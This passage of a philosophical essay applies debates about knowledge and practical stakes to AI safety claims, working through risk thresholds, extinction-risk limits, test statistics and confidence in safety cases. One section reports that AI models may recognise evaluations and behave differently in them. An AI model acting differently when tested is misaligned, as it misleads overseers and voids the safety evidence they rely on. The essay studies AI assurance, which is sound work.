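| Low Stakes | Low | Low | Yes |
| High Stakes | High | High | No |
| Ignorant High Stakes | High, but unknown to her | High, but unknown to her | No |
| Jill judges Hannah | High | Low | No |
| Hannah judges Bill | Low | High | No |

If these intuitions are right, Jill's indifference does not make it easier for Hannah to know. Similarly, the manager must meet the same standard even if a journalist who lives far from the grid cares little about blackouts.

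In Ignorant High Stakes, the real stakes seem to matter even though the person is unaware of them. Schroeder (2008), in *stakes, withholding, and the subject-sensitivity of ‘knows’*, argues that Hannah's belief is rational in this case, but that she is wrong to say she knows. He compares her to someone who fails to see a large sign outside the bank saying it will be closed on Saturday. Unseen counterevidence can take away a person's knowledge without making her irrational, and Schroeder thinks unnoticed stakes can do the same. Similarly, if the manager has no idea that the region's hospitals have let their backup generators rust, an investigator could conclude that the manager reasoned well but did not know the model was safe.

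Fantl and McGrath's condition alone does not produce this result, because it depends on what the manager should prefer given her own evidence. If nothing in that evidence suggests that the generators are rusty, it may be rational for her to connect the model.

Some philosophers doubt that high stakes take away knowledge so easily. In a review of Jason Stanley's *Knowledge and Practical Interests*, Duncan Pritchard mentions the electricians who rewired his flat. A mistake about whether the power was off could have been disastrous, but he finds it odd to conclude that they should think they didn't know it was off. A defender of Stanley could reply that electricians test the circuit, so they have much better evidence than a householder who remembers flipping a switch. High stakes would then make knowledge harder to get, but not impossible.

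### Whose stakes?

Stanley thinks that what a person knows depends partly on what is at stake for that person. Little is at stake for Bill, so on this view he should know that the bank will be open, and Stanley has to explain why Hannah seems right to deny that he does. On an alternative view, the speaker's situation affects whether it is true to say that someone knows something. McKenna defends a view of this type and argues that it can handle certain cases in which the speaker and the person being judged have different interests. But critics object that such views wrongly count Jill's remark as true because her own stakes are low.

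Grimm, in *Knowledge, Practical Interests, and Rising Tides*, calls this the "whose stakes?" problem and makes it harder by adding another person. Suppose neither Hannah nor the people listening to her care when the bank opens. Their colleague Allan, who has just asked them about it, does care, because he will lose his apartment if he can't deposit his paycheck in time. Grimm thinks it would still be natural to judge that Hannah doesn't know.

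Grimm concludes that the standard rises with the highest stakes involved, whether they belong to the believer, the person judging her or certain third parties. Grimm's explanation draws on Edward Craig's theory that people have a concept of knowledge because they depend on one another for information and need a way to mark reliable informants. At first, each person might ask only whether an informant is reliable enough for her own purposes. But since people pass information on, each wants the others to consider her needs too, and the standard comes to reflect what many people need.

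This also helps answer an objection to Stanley's type of view. If only the believer's stakes mattered, she could know more by caring less. Herman Cappelen and Ernest Lepore joke that someone who wanted to know whether penguins eat fish could take a drink instead of studying penguins. Grimm replies that how bad a mistake would normally be sets a default standard for each topic, however little a particular person cares. The standard is higher for knowing that a beach has no strong riptides than for knowing a neighbour's phone number. Grimm also counts whether the space shuttle's safety features work as a demanding topic, and the safety of a model that runs a grid surely is one too.

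There has to be some limit on whose losses count, because one can always imagine a person whose life depends on a phone number. Grimm counts only people who "might actually" come to rely on the belief. A host should consider moving a bowl of peanuts if a friend with a severe allergy may visit tomorrow, but not merely because such a visitor is conceivable.

### When the public has more to lose than the developer

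It is easier to see what is at issue between a developer and the public with the help of three notions of stakes from Baumann, in *What’s a(t) stake?*. Event-stakes concern what may happen to someone whatever she does, as when a tornado might hit her house. Knowledge-stakes concern what happens if she acts on a proposition p that may be false. Baumann measures them as follows, where U is the value of an outcome and P is a probability:

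knowledge-stakes = |U(acting on p when p is true) − U(acting on p when p is false)| × P(p is false)

Action-stakes depend on how much better one available action is than another. If one road at a fork leads to heaven and the other to hell, and each is equally likely to be the road to heaven, you have no reason to prefer either, so the action-stakes are very low. But the knowledge-stakes of "heaven is to the left" are enormous. The grid manager would be in a similar position if she had to connect one of two models tonight and both had done equally well in the tests.

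To apply the formula to the company, let p be the safety claim and use money as a rough measure of value. Suppose the company would gain $10 million by connecting a safe model and lose $90 million if the model caused a catastrophic blackout, a difference of $100 million. If the chance of such a blackout is 1 in 1,000, the knowledge-stakes are $100 million × 0.001, or $100,000. If we instead count the gains and losses of everyone in the region, and the difference is $50 billion, the knowledge-stakes are $50 million, or 500 times as high on the same evidence.

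Baumann notes that verdicts about stakes depend on how subjectively one understands a person's interests. He leaves that choice open, but it matters a great deal for safety claims. If what a company should prefer depends only on what it cares about, a company that cares only about its finances could satisfy Fantl and McGrath's condition with less evidence than one that also cares about hospital patients. By the same reasoning, Clifford's insured shipowner would have needed less evidence than an uninsured one, which seems backwards.

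Grimm's account avoids part of the problem. If a hospital director puts off buying generators because the company says the model is safe, she is relying on the company's belief, so her stakes count. But most residents will never hear of the safety claim. The company's decision could harm them anyway, and counting their losses means extending Grimm's view to people who don't rely on the belief.

A more direct reason to count the residents' possible losses is that the company ought to consider them when it decides whether to connect the model, even if it doesn't want to. If those losses make more testing the better choice, the company should not act as if the model were safe. A defender of encroachment can apply the condition to what the company ought to prefer, so that indifference to the public doesn't make the belief that the model is safe easier to justify.

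### Passing a finding on

People often make a safety finding for one purpose and use it for another. Baumann describes a difficulty that arises even when the evidence applies equally well to both. In the example, you are standing by a frozen lake with your arch-enemy, who weighs the same as you. You might know that the ice will hold him, because little is at stake for you if it doesn't. You could then deduce that it will hold you too, but the stakes for you may be too high for you to know that.

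Suppose, in the same way, that the company first runs the model on a small test grid that supplies only an empty warehouse. The manager knows that the model will run this grid properly for a year, and that the regional grid is the same in every way that affects the model's behaviour. It would be alarming if a belief she formed when only a warehouse was at risk let her deduce that the model will run the regional grid safely. Fantl and McGrath restrict their argument by allowing that a person may know something now that she would no longer know if she faced a high-stakes choice. So even if the manager was justified in her belief about the warehouse, she may not still be justified once she has to rely on it for hospitals.

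In practice the evidence rarely carries over so well. Bloomfield and Rushby attach a "sideclaim" to a step in a safety argument to record the conditions the step depends on, such as its scope or the accuracy of a system model. A sideclaim for the email tests might be that staff read every draft. Anyone hoping to reuse the result for the grid would see at once that this condition no longer holds.

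The standard of the original assessment also matters. Aviation, industrial electronics and carmaking have graded levels of assurance for systems that pose different risks, and Bloomfield and Rushby accept less evidence and rigour where less is at risk, to save money. A finding about email might therefore rest on weaker evidence than a finding about the grid, even if both assessments were done carefully.

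If the grid operator phones the testing firm and hears only that the model is safe, she is in the same position as Hannah talking to Bill. Stanley could accept that the testers know the model is safe while she does not. On Grimm's view, the testers may not know it either if a grid operator might actually rely on their word, even if they had no idea she would call. Either way, before she adopts their belief, she needs to find out what they examined, under what conditions and to what standard.

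## Setting the threshold from the costs of error

The manager can calculate a minimum standard for her own safety claim if she can put rough values on what she stands to gain and lose. Let c be her credence that the model is safe. Compared with waiting, connecting a safe model gains B and connecting an unsafe one loses L. The expected value of connecting it is therefore

c × B − (1 − c) × L

and waiting has a value of zero. Connecting the model is better than waiting if c × B is greater than (1 − c) × L, which works out to

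c > L / (L + B)

The threshold depends only on how many times bigger the loss is than the gain:

| L/B | Her credence in safety must exceed | So the risk must be below |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.9 | 1 in 10 |
| 999 | 0.999 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 999,999 | 0.999999 | 1 in 1,000,000 |

The first row fits the company's own finances in the earlier example, where it could gain $10 million or lose $90 million. The second row fits the whole region, if a year with a safe model is worth $50 million to the people there and a catastrophic blackout would cost them $49.95 billion. The third row fits a case where the loss is the same but the manager would save only $50,000 by not waiting, perhaps because she is deciding whether to test for one more day.

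L should include only losses that waiting would avoid, though, and a single day of testing probably wouldn't prevent the blackout. Suppose two more months of tests would cost the region about $8.3 million in lost benefits and would have an even chance of revealing a catastrophic fault if there is one. If the model is unsafe, the tests save about $25 billion on average, so L/B is about 3,000. The manager should skip the tests only if she puts the risk below about 1 in 3,000. If the tests had just a 1 in 20 chance of revealing the fault, the limit would be about 1 in 300. But she could also never connect the model, and compared with that, the limit is still 1 in 1,000. She should use the strictest limit, because she should connect the model now only if doing so is better than all her other options.

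A purist can treat the result as a rule about when to connect the model. Under Fantl and McGrath's condition, the manager also needs a credence above L/(L + B) to be justified in believing that the model is safe, and she may need more.

### Why higher stakes don't always raise the bar

If B and L grow by the same factor, the threshold stays the same. For example, if the company connects its model to ten identical grids and this multiplies both the possible gain and the possible loss by ten, the manager doesn't need a higher credence than she needed for one grid. Weatherson (2024) builds a theory of knowledge around this point and holds that people lose knowledge when they face long odds, whether or not the stakes are high. For instance, he knows what he had for breakfast, but he wouldn't bet on it at a billion to one.

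In practice, a bigger catastrophe often raises the threshold, because losses can grow faster than gains. Neighbouring regions can send generators to a region that has lost power, but not if they have all lost power too. Ten simultaneous blackouts could therefore be much more than ten times as bad as one, while ten well-run grids are probably about ten times as useful as one.

Defenders of pragmatic encroachment often rely on the ideas that knowledge must be practically adequate and that higher stakes make it harder to know things. Anderson and Hawthorne (2019), in *Knowledge, practical adequacy and stakes*, show that these two ideas don't fit together. They consider measuring the stakes by how much a person could regret her choice, meaning the largest possible gap between what she gets and what she could have had. The invented figures below apply this measure to three decisions about a model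 that the manager thinks is 80% likely to be safe.

| Decision | Gain if safe | Loss if unsafe | Greatest possible regret | Credence needed | Is 0.8 enough? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Try the model on a small grid | 1 | 9 | 9 | 0.9 | No |
| Replace a failing control system | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.5 | Yes |
| Replace a control system that works well | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.999 | No |

She could regret replacing the failing system far more than trying the model on a small grid, yet her credence is high enough to justify only the replacement. The thresholds are also very different depending on whether the old system is failing or working well, even though the stakes are the same.

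Fantl and McGrath accept this result for stakes measured by regret. The result is consistent with their view, which requires only that stakes make a difference in some pairs of cases.

Anderson and Hawthorne also point out that the price of checking can affect practical adequacy. Suppose the worried passenger wants to ask an attendant whether the train stops in Foxboro, and the attendant says an answer will cost $500. Boarding without asking might now be her best option, but it would be bizarre if hearing the price gave her knowledge of where the train stops. Fantl and McGrath reply, as they do in the birthday party case, that she still can't rely on the train stopping in Foxboro, because the price of an answer is no reason to stop worrying about whether it does.

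The same is true of safety tests. If the testing firm doubles its fee, the manager saves more by skipping the tests, so her threshold for connecting the model falls. The higher fee may be a reason to connect the model sooner, but it gives her no evidence about whether the model is safe.

### When a risk is small enough to ignore

In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, Price (2023) proposes a principle that seems to conflict with this: the more disastrous a potential failure, the more improbable it must be before people can safely ignore it. The principle includes the size of the loss but not the gain.

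The conflict mostly disappears once we consider what people gain by ignoring a risk, which is usually just the time and effort they would have spent monitoring it. That saving is about the same whether the possible disaster would kill ten people or ten million, so L/B rises with the size of the disaster. Price's principle also applies directly to belief, because believing outright that a model is safe largely means ignoring the possibility that it isn't, as Ross and Schroeder's traveller ignores the possibility of a faulty ticket scanner. Someone can consider a risk too serious to ignore and still decide that it is worth taking.

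Price argues that when one kind of mistake is much worse than the other, the burden of proof should be unequal too. He quotes the philosopher Heather Douglas, who says that emergency rooms accept many false alarms to avoid missing a heart attack, while courts let some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent. Price thinks the heavier burden in the AI debate falls on people who want to set aside worries about catastrophe, even if they are experts.

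He illustrates the danger of getting this wrong with the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. The night before had been very cold, and engineers at Thiokol, which supplied the rubbery seals in the booster rockets, had warned that the seals might fail and recommended a delay. A NASA official asked whether they wanted him to wait until April, and Thiokol's managers overruled the engineers.

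NASA's management said it aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure. The engineers the physicist Richard Feynman surveyed for the official inquiry put the risk at about 1 in 100. At a risk of 1 in 100, launching made sense only if the benefit of going ahead that day was more than 1/99 of what NASA would lose in a disaster, assuming a delay would have avoided the danger. That estimate was for launches in general, and Thiokol's engineers had a particular reason to fear the Challenger launch.

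### Proposed limits

Regulators in many industries state how much risk they will accept. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, by Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), describes two ways to do this for AI. A capability threshold identifies abilities that would make a system too dangerous, while a risk threshold limits the risk directly. A risk threshold might require that a system not raise the chance of cybercriminals causing a certain amount of damage by more than a certain number of percentage points. Koessler and colleagues consider risk thresholds more principled but harder to apply.

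*Upper Bounds on Tolerable Risk* collects limits from other fields. American guidance says aircraft failures likely to kill many people should happen less than once in a billion flight-hours. For a large release of radiation from a nuclear reactor, the American figure is once in 100,000 years, while the French and Russian figures are once in 10 million. Some of these fields also expect engineers to make risks "as low as reasonably practicable", so even a risk within the limit is too high if they could easily reduce it. The formula implies the same when little would be lost by waiting.

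Several people have proposed limits for AI that could kill everyone or cause a similarly permanent disaster. The table's last column shows how many times larger the loss would have to be than the gain for each limit to be the break-even point. Not everyone who proposed a limit derived it this way.

| Proposal | Limit | What it covers | Implied L/B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aaronson | 2% | Continued AI development | 49 |
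| Cap for an AI company | 0.25% | The company's whole lifetime | 399 |
| Price | About 1 in 10 million | No stated period | About 10 million |
| Russell | About 1 in 100 million | One year | About 100 million |

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson uses the term "Faust parameter" for the highest risk of extinction from AI that a person would accept. Häggström (2025) explains in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* that Aaronson sets his own at 2% because he thinks the hope that AI will save humanity from other threats to its survival is worth that much risk. Häggström doesn't give a number for his own limit, but he thinks the current risk is well into double-digit percentages and far above what he would accept.

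The 0.25% cap is a rough guess at how much risk would be acceptable under most people's moral views if the company were under no outside pressure to hurry. It accounts for the people who would die of old age during a delay. A cap on each company is not enough by itself. If ten companies each reached the 0.25% cap and their risks were independent, the total risk would be about 2.5%.

Price starts from commercial aviation, where about 100,000 flights a day and perhaps three serious accidents a year give a rate of roughly 1 serious accident per 10 million flights. He offers this as a very crude upper bound on the acceptable risk from AI that threatens humanity. A stricter limit would be easy to defend, because a crash kills at most a few hundred people and the airline industry can learn from it.

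Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, gave his figure in December 2025 testimony for the lawsuit between Elon Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. According to PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI*, he said the risk from AI should be no worse than the background risk from events like asteroid strikes, and that people would accept something close to 1 in 100 million per year. Over fifty years that adds up to 1 in 2 million, which is 40,000 times stricter than Aaronson's limit.

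Russell and Aaronson differ so much partly because Aaronson counts the benefits of AI, while Russell compares AI with asteroids, which have none. People tolerate the risk from asteroids because they have little choice, so their tolerance is weak evidence of what they would risk for a cure for cancer. But people can use Russell's limit without agreeing on the value of AI. If AI added no more danger than asteroids do, even someone who expected little benefit from it would have little reason to object.

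Setting a strict limit is easier than showing that a system meets it. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI called safety cases an aspiration for its training runs and acknowledged that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

### How risks add up over many releases

Häggström warns against applying a limit like Aaronson's separately to each new model. If a 2% risk is acceptable for one version of GPT, it is presumably acceptable for the next version too, and for each new Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek. If the risks are independent, the chance of getting through n releases without a catastrophe is 0.98^n. This chance first falls below half at the 35th release, to about 49.3%, which means humanity would more likely than not be extinct.

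Developers would have to keep the risk from each release to about 1 in 1,700 to limit the total risk over 35 releases to 2%, and to about 1 in 14,000 to limit it to 0.25%.

The risks of successive releases may not be independent. Suppose the only danger is a 2% chance that a training method has a fatal flaw, which would show up in the first model built with it. If that model is safe, later models built with the same method add no risk, and the total stays at 2%. But the flaw might appear only in more capable models, and then a series of safe releases would be less reassuring. Either way, someone who sets a risk limit for one release needs to know how many others will follow.

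### What waiting costs

A limit can look prudent only because the person who set it overlooked what people lose by waiting. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) tries to estimate that loss for superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms people at almost everything. Bostrom thinks such an AI could cure diseases and reverse ageing. In the meantime, about 170,000 people die every day.

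Russell has said that governments are letting companies "play Russian roulette with every human being on earth", as Bove reported in *Big Tech execs playing ‘Russian roulette’ in the AI arms race* (2026). Bostrom prefers to compare humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation. She might die during the operation, but without it the disease will eventually kill her.

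His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. Without it, the average person alive today has about 40 years left. With it, people might face the same yearly risk of death as a healthy 20-year-old does now, and live for another 1,400 years on average. If launching has a probability x of killing everyone immediately, it raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

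which is true for any x below about 97%. In terms of the earlier formula, L is 40 years and B is 1,360, so the threshold for credence in safety is only about 0.03. If superintelligence would add just 20 years to people's lives, the threshold would be about 0.67.

Bostrom's result shows why the formula gives only a minimum for belief. A dying patient may reasonably choose an operation with a 10% chance of survival, but she would be wrong to believe she will survive. Similarly, if Bostrom's figures are right, someone who thinks superintelligence is 90% likely to kill everyone could still raise people's life expectancy by launching it, but she would not be justified in believing it was safe.

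People could also launch later, once safety researchers have made more progress. When Bostrom allows for this, the best delay is usually less than ten years, unless the initial risk is very high and safety work is slow. In his more detailed models, the best plan is often to develop the technology quickly and then pause for months or a few years before deploying it, because researchers can learn the most when they have the actual system to study.

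Bostrom also mentions a simpler model by Binder, in which waiting is worthwhile as long as the yearly percentage growth in the chance of a safe launch exceeds the yearly risk of dying from something else before the launch. Suppose a launch today has an 80% chance of being safe. If the only other risk is a 0.1% yearly chance that something else destroys humanity, another year of safety work is worthwhile if it raises that 80% to 80.1%. If we instead count ordinary deaths, which run at about 2.5% a year in Bostrom's model, the work has to raise the chance to a little over 82%.

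So how long to wait depends heavily on whose lives we count. Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* counts only people alive now. When critics objected in an online discussion, he replied that he would not argue that this is the right stance, or the one he would endorse all things considered. He had earlier estimated the number of future people on Earth at 10^16, over a million times today's population, and considered that estimate conservative. Extinction would prevent all of them from living, whereas a delay of a few years would make little difference to most of them, so counting them would justify a much longer wait.

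Häggström adds in *Full speed ahead!* that the model leaves out what people want. He suspects that most people would refuse even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in exchange for living to 1,000. He wants a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anyone builds superintelligence, but he doesn't think every person should have a veto, since that would amount to a ban.

Consent matters partly because the people making the decision may have unusual interests. On Bostrom's analysis, old and sick people should prefer an earlier launch because they have less time to wait. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* suggests that a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity, but that people who care only about their own survival should accept a higher risk. If a company's leaders ought to consider everyone they put at risk, they shouldn't base the acceptable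 level of risk on their own life expectancy.

Waiting can also be dangerous. Bostrom worries that a badly designed pause could drive research underground or into the military, or let computer hardware improve so that progress leaps ahead when it resumes. If so, waiting avoids less danger than it seems to, which makes L smaller and lowers the threshold.

Few safety claims involve benefits on this scale. A model that runs a grid won't reverse ageing, so the manager should count only the deaths that connecting it sooner would prevent, not 170,000 a day. Suppose it would prevent enough ordinary power cuts over the next two months to save two lives, but a catastrophic blackout would kill 5,000 people. If we count only lives, and further tests would reliably reveal the danger, she should skip them only if the risk of that blackout is below about 1 in 2,500.

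### Tiny chances of enormous losses

If L is large enough, the formula can rule out almost anything. Philosophers call this kind of problem "Pascal's mugging", after a story in which an unarmed mugger persuades Pascal to hand over his wallet by promising an enormous reward. However much Pascal doubts that the mugger will pay, the mugger can promise a reward large enough to make up for it. Someone could block any technology in the same way by describing a terrible enough disaster.

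A new model with a one-in-a-million chance of killing all 8 billion people would kill 8,000 people on average, which Häggström calls "an awful lot of corpses to build a single technical product on". If we count Bostrom's 10^16 future people instead, the average rises to 10 billion deaths. Häggström gives the figure of 8,000 serious weight, but he won't say it settles the matter, because decision theorists still disagree about multiplying very small probabilities by very large losses. He is sure that some risks are too small to matter, such as the risk that crossing a street sets off a global catastrophe. He says the chance of that is probably more than 1 in 10^30, since a wrong turn in Sarajevo in 1914 helped to start a world war.

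Price agrees that the objection is reasonable in general, and thinks any practical answer will have to rely on the expertise of the people raising the alarm. But he thinks it is irrelevant to AI, because the probabilities people claim are far from tiny. That was still true in September 2026, when Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported that researchers put the chance of catastrophe at 10%, 20% or sometimes far higher.

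Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) quotes the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who thinks any such number is a wild guess and that doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. But a sceptic has to be very confident to put the risk as low as Price's limit. If she thinks there is a 1 in 10 chance that the risk is 10%, and otherwise no risk, her credence in a catastrophe should be 1%, which is 100,000 times the limit.

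Price's reply works less well for a claim about one system, because the high estimates, like Hubinger's, are mostly about where AI development will lead. The first manager can't rule out that one of his model's emails will set off a chain of events that ends in catastrophe, but he can't rule that out for emails his staff write either. Unless he has reason to think the model makes such a chain more likely, the possibility shouldn't affect his decision.

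## Testing whether the evidence is strong enough

Suppose the grid manager has weighed the gains and losses and settled on a limit of 0.25% for the coming year, the same figure as the proposed cap for an AI company. Her credence that the model is safe must then be above 99.75%. She has test results, a safety case that draws on them, and the doubts about AI she had before reading either.

### How many clean trials she needs

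Suppose each trial is a simulated year in which the model runs a copy of the grid. If the model has probability p of causing a catastrophe in each trial, the probability that it causes none in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n.

A clean record counts against any value of p that would have made such a record unlikely. Statisticians often draw the line at 5%, so the highest value of p they can't rule out is the one for which

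(1 − p)^n = 0.05

When n is large, the solution is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. To show with 95% confidence that the risk is below 0.25%, the manager needs about 1,200 clean trials. To show that it is below one in a million, she would need 3 million.

A single simulated catastrophe would raise the 1,200 to about 1,900. In practice, the engineers would want to fix the model after such a failure, and they would have to restart the count because the fixed model is a new version.

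"95% confidence" here means that a model with a 0.25% risk would pass all 1,200 trials only about one time in twenty. It does not mean that the manager should be 95% sure the risk is below 0.25%. More dangerous models would pass even less often, about 1 time in 400 with a 0.5% risk and about 1 time in 170,000 with a 1% risk. So if the trials meet the formula's conditions, the manager has little reason to fear that the true risk is far above her limit.

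She could not get this evidence by watching the model run a real grid, because she would need 1,200 years without a catastrophe. Counting days instead of years doesn't shorten the wait, because her limit becomes about 1 in 146,000 per day, which requires 438,000 days without a catastrophe, or 1,200 years.

### Why AI tests rarely meet the conditions

The formula works only if the trials are independent and representative. Independent trials are like separate tosses of the same coin. Representative trials give the model the same mix of situations it will face on the real grid.

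Suppose the testers write 40 scenarios and run each one 30 times. If the model handles a given scenario in much the same way every time, the 1,200 runs provide little more evidence than 40 trials would, and the risk could be as high as 7%. More runs of the same scenarios would barely change that.

The scenarios also include only the problems that somebody thought of. A real winter might combine an ice storm, a broken sensor and an engineer who misreads an alarm. Testers can include far more storms than a normal year has, which makes a clean record stronger evidence if they have guessed the dangers correctly. But then 3/n no longer measures the yearly risk.

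An AI model may also recognise a test and behave differently in it. METR was concerned about this with Claude Opus 4.6, and the worry remains with newer models. Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (November 2026) quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising when it was being evaluated. If the grid model can always tell the simulator from the grid, even a million clean trials would show only how it behaves in simulators.

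### Why testing alone is not enough

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, argue that testing alone is enough only for everyday risks. Engineers who build critical computer systems typically aim for less than one failure in a billion demands. Under the 3/n rule, showing this would take 3 billion demands without a failure, or 95 years of testing at one demand per second. So they also rely on a nearly complete understanding of how the system works, what could go wrong, and how the design prevents it.

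Bloomfield and Rushby think nobody can currently have that understanding of an AI model. Engineers don't design its inner workings, which emerge from training on a large but limited set of examples and are too opaque to study in detail. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore recommend trusting the model as little as possible and surrounding it with simpler systems that engineers understand. On the grid, for instance, a conventional safety switch could block any command that would overload a power line.

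A guard like this can greatly reduce the testing needed. Suppose the switch misses at most 1 in 20 of the catastrophes the model would otherwise cause. The model's own risk could then be as high as 5% a year, and the risk with the switch in place would still be within the limit, since 5% of 5% is 0.25%. About 60 clean trials of the model and 60 of the switch would support those two figures, each with 95% confidence.

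This works only if the switch is no worse than usual at catching the model's most dangerous mistakes. The switch also has to recognise danger, and Bloomfield and Rushby point out that a guard for a self-driving car needs AI just to identify other vehicles. Separate tests of the model and the switch could also miss accidents caused by how the two interact, since many failures of complex systems happen even though every component works as specified.

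### Combining several claims

The manager still needs an argument that connects this evidence to her safety claim. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) warns that without a sound argument connecting them, claims and evidence create only the appearance of assurance.

Suppose her argument holds only if five subclaims are true: the model will not issue harmful commands unprompted, no intruder will take control of it, the safety switch will work, the engineers will notice trouble in time, and the simulator resembles the grid. She is 99% confident in each. How confident can she be in all five?

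If she knows nothing about how her doubts are related, she can use the sum-of-doubts formula. Her doubt about a subclaim is 1 minus her confidence in it, or 1% here. Writing d for doubt and c for confidence,

confidence in the whole ≥ 1 − (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ)

which guarantees her only 95%. If the subclaims are independent, she can use the product formula:

confidence in the whole = c₁ × c₂ × … × cₙ

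This gives 0.99^5, or about 95.1%. To guarantee the 99.75% she needs, her confidence in the five subclaims would have to average 99.95%.

Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, tried both formulas on a small part of a safety case about cyberattacks, the argument that a developer could detect a new kind of AI-enabled attack and take the model offline within seven days. The argument had seven elements, including the reliability of the evidence for each step. With invented but plausible confidences of 60% to 90% in the elements, the product formula gave about 17% confidence in the whole argument, and the sum-of-doubts formula gave zero. Reaching even 95% would have required about 99.3% confidence in every element.

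Bloomfield and Rushby proposed both formulas for safety cases, but by December 2025 they no longer recommended them for general use. Each additional subclaim that is at all uncertain lowers the result, so a thorough safety case can score worse than a careless one. The formulas also largely fail to account for why an argument has several subclaims. Two subclaims might cover different dangers, or they might be separate reasons to believe the same thing, in which case the second should raise confidence.

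Their replacement uses a different calculation depending on how the subclaims are related. They illustrate it with three subclaims held with 90%, 85% and 80% confidence:

| How the subclaims are related | Calculation | Confidence in the whole |
|---|---|---|
| All are needed, and their doubts may not overlap | Subtract the sum of the doubts from 1 | 55% |
| All are needed, and they are independent | Multiply the confidences | 61% |
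| Each step depends on the steps before it | Multiply, using the confidence in each step if the earlier ones succeed | 76% |
| Each covers an equal share of the possibilities | Average the confidences | 85% |
| The weaker ones add nothing to the strongest | Take the highest confidence | 90% |
| Each is an independent reason for the same conclusion | Multiply the doubts and subtract from 1 | 99.7% |

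In the third row, success in the earlier steps is assumed to raise confidence in the second step to 89% and in the third to 95%.

The manager might use a weighted version of the average. Suppose she thinks there is a 20% chance of a severe storm this year. She is 99.9% confident that the model will be safe if there is no such storm, and 98% confident if there is one. Her overall confidence is 0.8 × 99.9% + 0.2 × 98%, or 99.52%. That leaves a risk of 0.48%, nearly twice her limit. Even if she became certain that the model was safe in milder years, storms alone would leave a risk of 0.4%, so she should focus her next round of tests on storms.

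The last row is the most appealing and the easiest to misuse. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of two ways to check that a program contains no unreachable code. If testing gives 95% confidence and an automated analysis of the code gives 90%, the remaining doubt is 5% of 10%, or 0.5%, which leaves 99.5% confidence. But this assumes that the two methods are independent. If assessors are 90% confident of that, the calculation multiplies 99.5% by 90%, which gives about 90%.

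That seems too harsh, because testing alone had already given 95%, and learning that the methods overlap would not lower that figure. If we keep the 95% for the case where they overlap, the result is 0.9 × 99.5% + 0.1 × 95%, or about 99%. For an AI model, though, independence is often the hardest part to establish. Two behavioural tests might look very different and still both fail because the model recognises them as tests.

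Bloomfield and Rushby recommend that assessors first check the argument's logic and look hard for objections, and only then use these calculations, mainly to compare options and find weak points. They do not expect any of the calculations to make up for a bad argument.

### When the argument itself may be flawed

Suppose the manager's safety case survives all this and concludes that the risk is only 0.1%. Should she now put the risk at 0.1%?

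Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain why she shouldn't. A calculation of risk assumes that the argument behind it is sound, and its authors could be wrong about that. Let X be the catastrophe and A the proposition that the argument is sound. If the catastrophe happens, the argument is either sound or flawed, so

P(X) = P(X and A) + P(X and not-A)

By the definition of conditional probability, this is the same as

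P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not-A) × P(not-A)

A safety case supplies only P(X | A), the risk if the argument is sound. Readers have to estimate the rest for themselves.

Ord and colleagues imagine a report that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. The argument looks so solid that a reader thinks there is only a 1 in 1,000 chance that it is flawed. If it is flawed, she puts the chance of a catastrophe at 1 in 1,000. The overall risk is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the reported figure. If the catastrophe did happen, it would be far more likely that the argument was flawed than that it was sound.

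For the grid, suppose the manager thinks there is a 5% chance that the safety case is flawed, and that the risk would be 10% if it were. The total is

0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 10% = 0.595%

or about 0.6%. The reported risk was well within her limit, but the total is more than double it. Refining the 0.1% would achieve very little, because 0.5 percentage points of the total come from the possibility of a flaw. Even a safety case that claimed zero risk would leave her above 0.25%. To meet the limit, she would have to bring the chance of a flaw down to about 1.5%, or find precautions that would keep the risk low even if the argument were wrong.

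Her 5% is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite a check of papers in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* that found errors in about 11% of the statistical results, mostly from rounding and copying. They also estimate from hospital studies that staff get drug doses wrong 1% to 2% of the time, even though patients' lives are at risk. Many such errors don't change the conclusion, but a safety case can also go wrong in other ways. Ord and colleagues distinguish between an argument's theory, the model based on that theory, and the calculations. For the grid, the theory might be that behaviour in simulations predicts behaviour in use, and the model would be the simulator. If the manager is 97% confident in the theory, 98.5% confident in the simulator given the theory, and 99.5% confident in the calculations, she is only about 95% confident in the argument.

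If the argument is flawed, the true risk could in general be either lower or higher than reported, as Ord and colleagues agree. But when a report puts the risk close to zero, the true risk can be only slightly lower, while it could be much higher. How much the total rises depends on the reason for distrusting the argument. METR found fault with several steps in Anthropic's argument about Claude Opus 4.6 and still agreed that the risk was very low, so learning that a safety case is flawed does not always justify a figure as high as 10%.

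Any safety argument could be mistaken, but a second argument can help. Suppose another team writes a safety case by a different method, also with a 5% chance of being flawed, and the risk is 0.1% as long as at least one of the two is sound. If their flaws are independent, both are flawed only 0.25% of the time, and the total risk falls to about 0.12%. If the second is flawed in half of the cases where the first is, the total risk is about 0.35%, which is still too high. So the manager would gain more from a team that questions the simulator than from one that runs it again.

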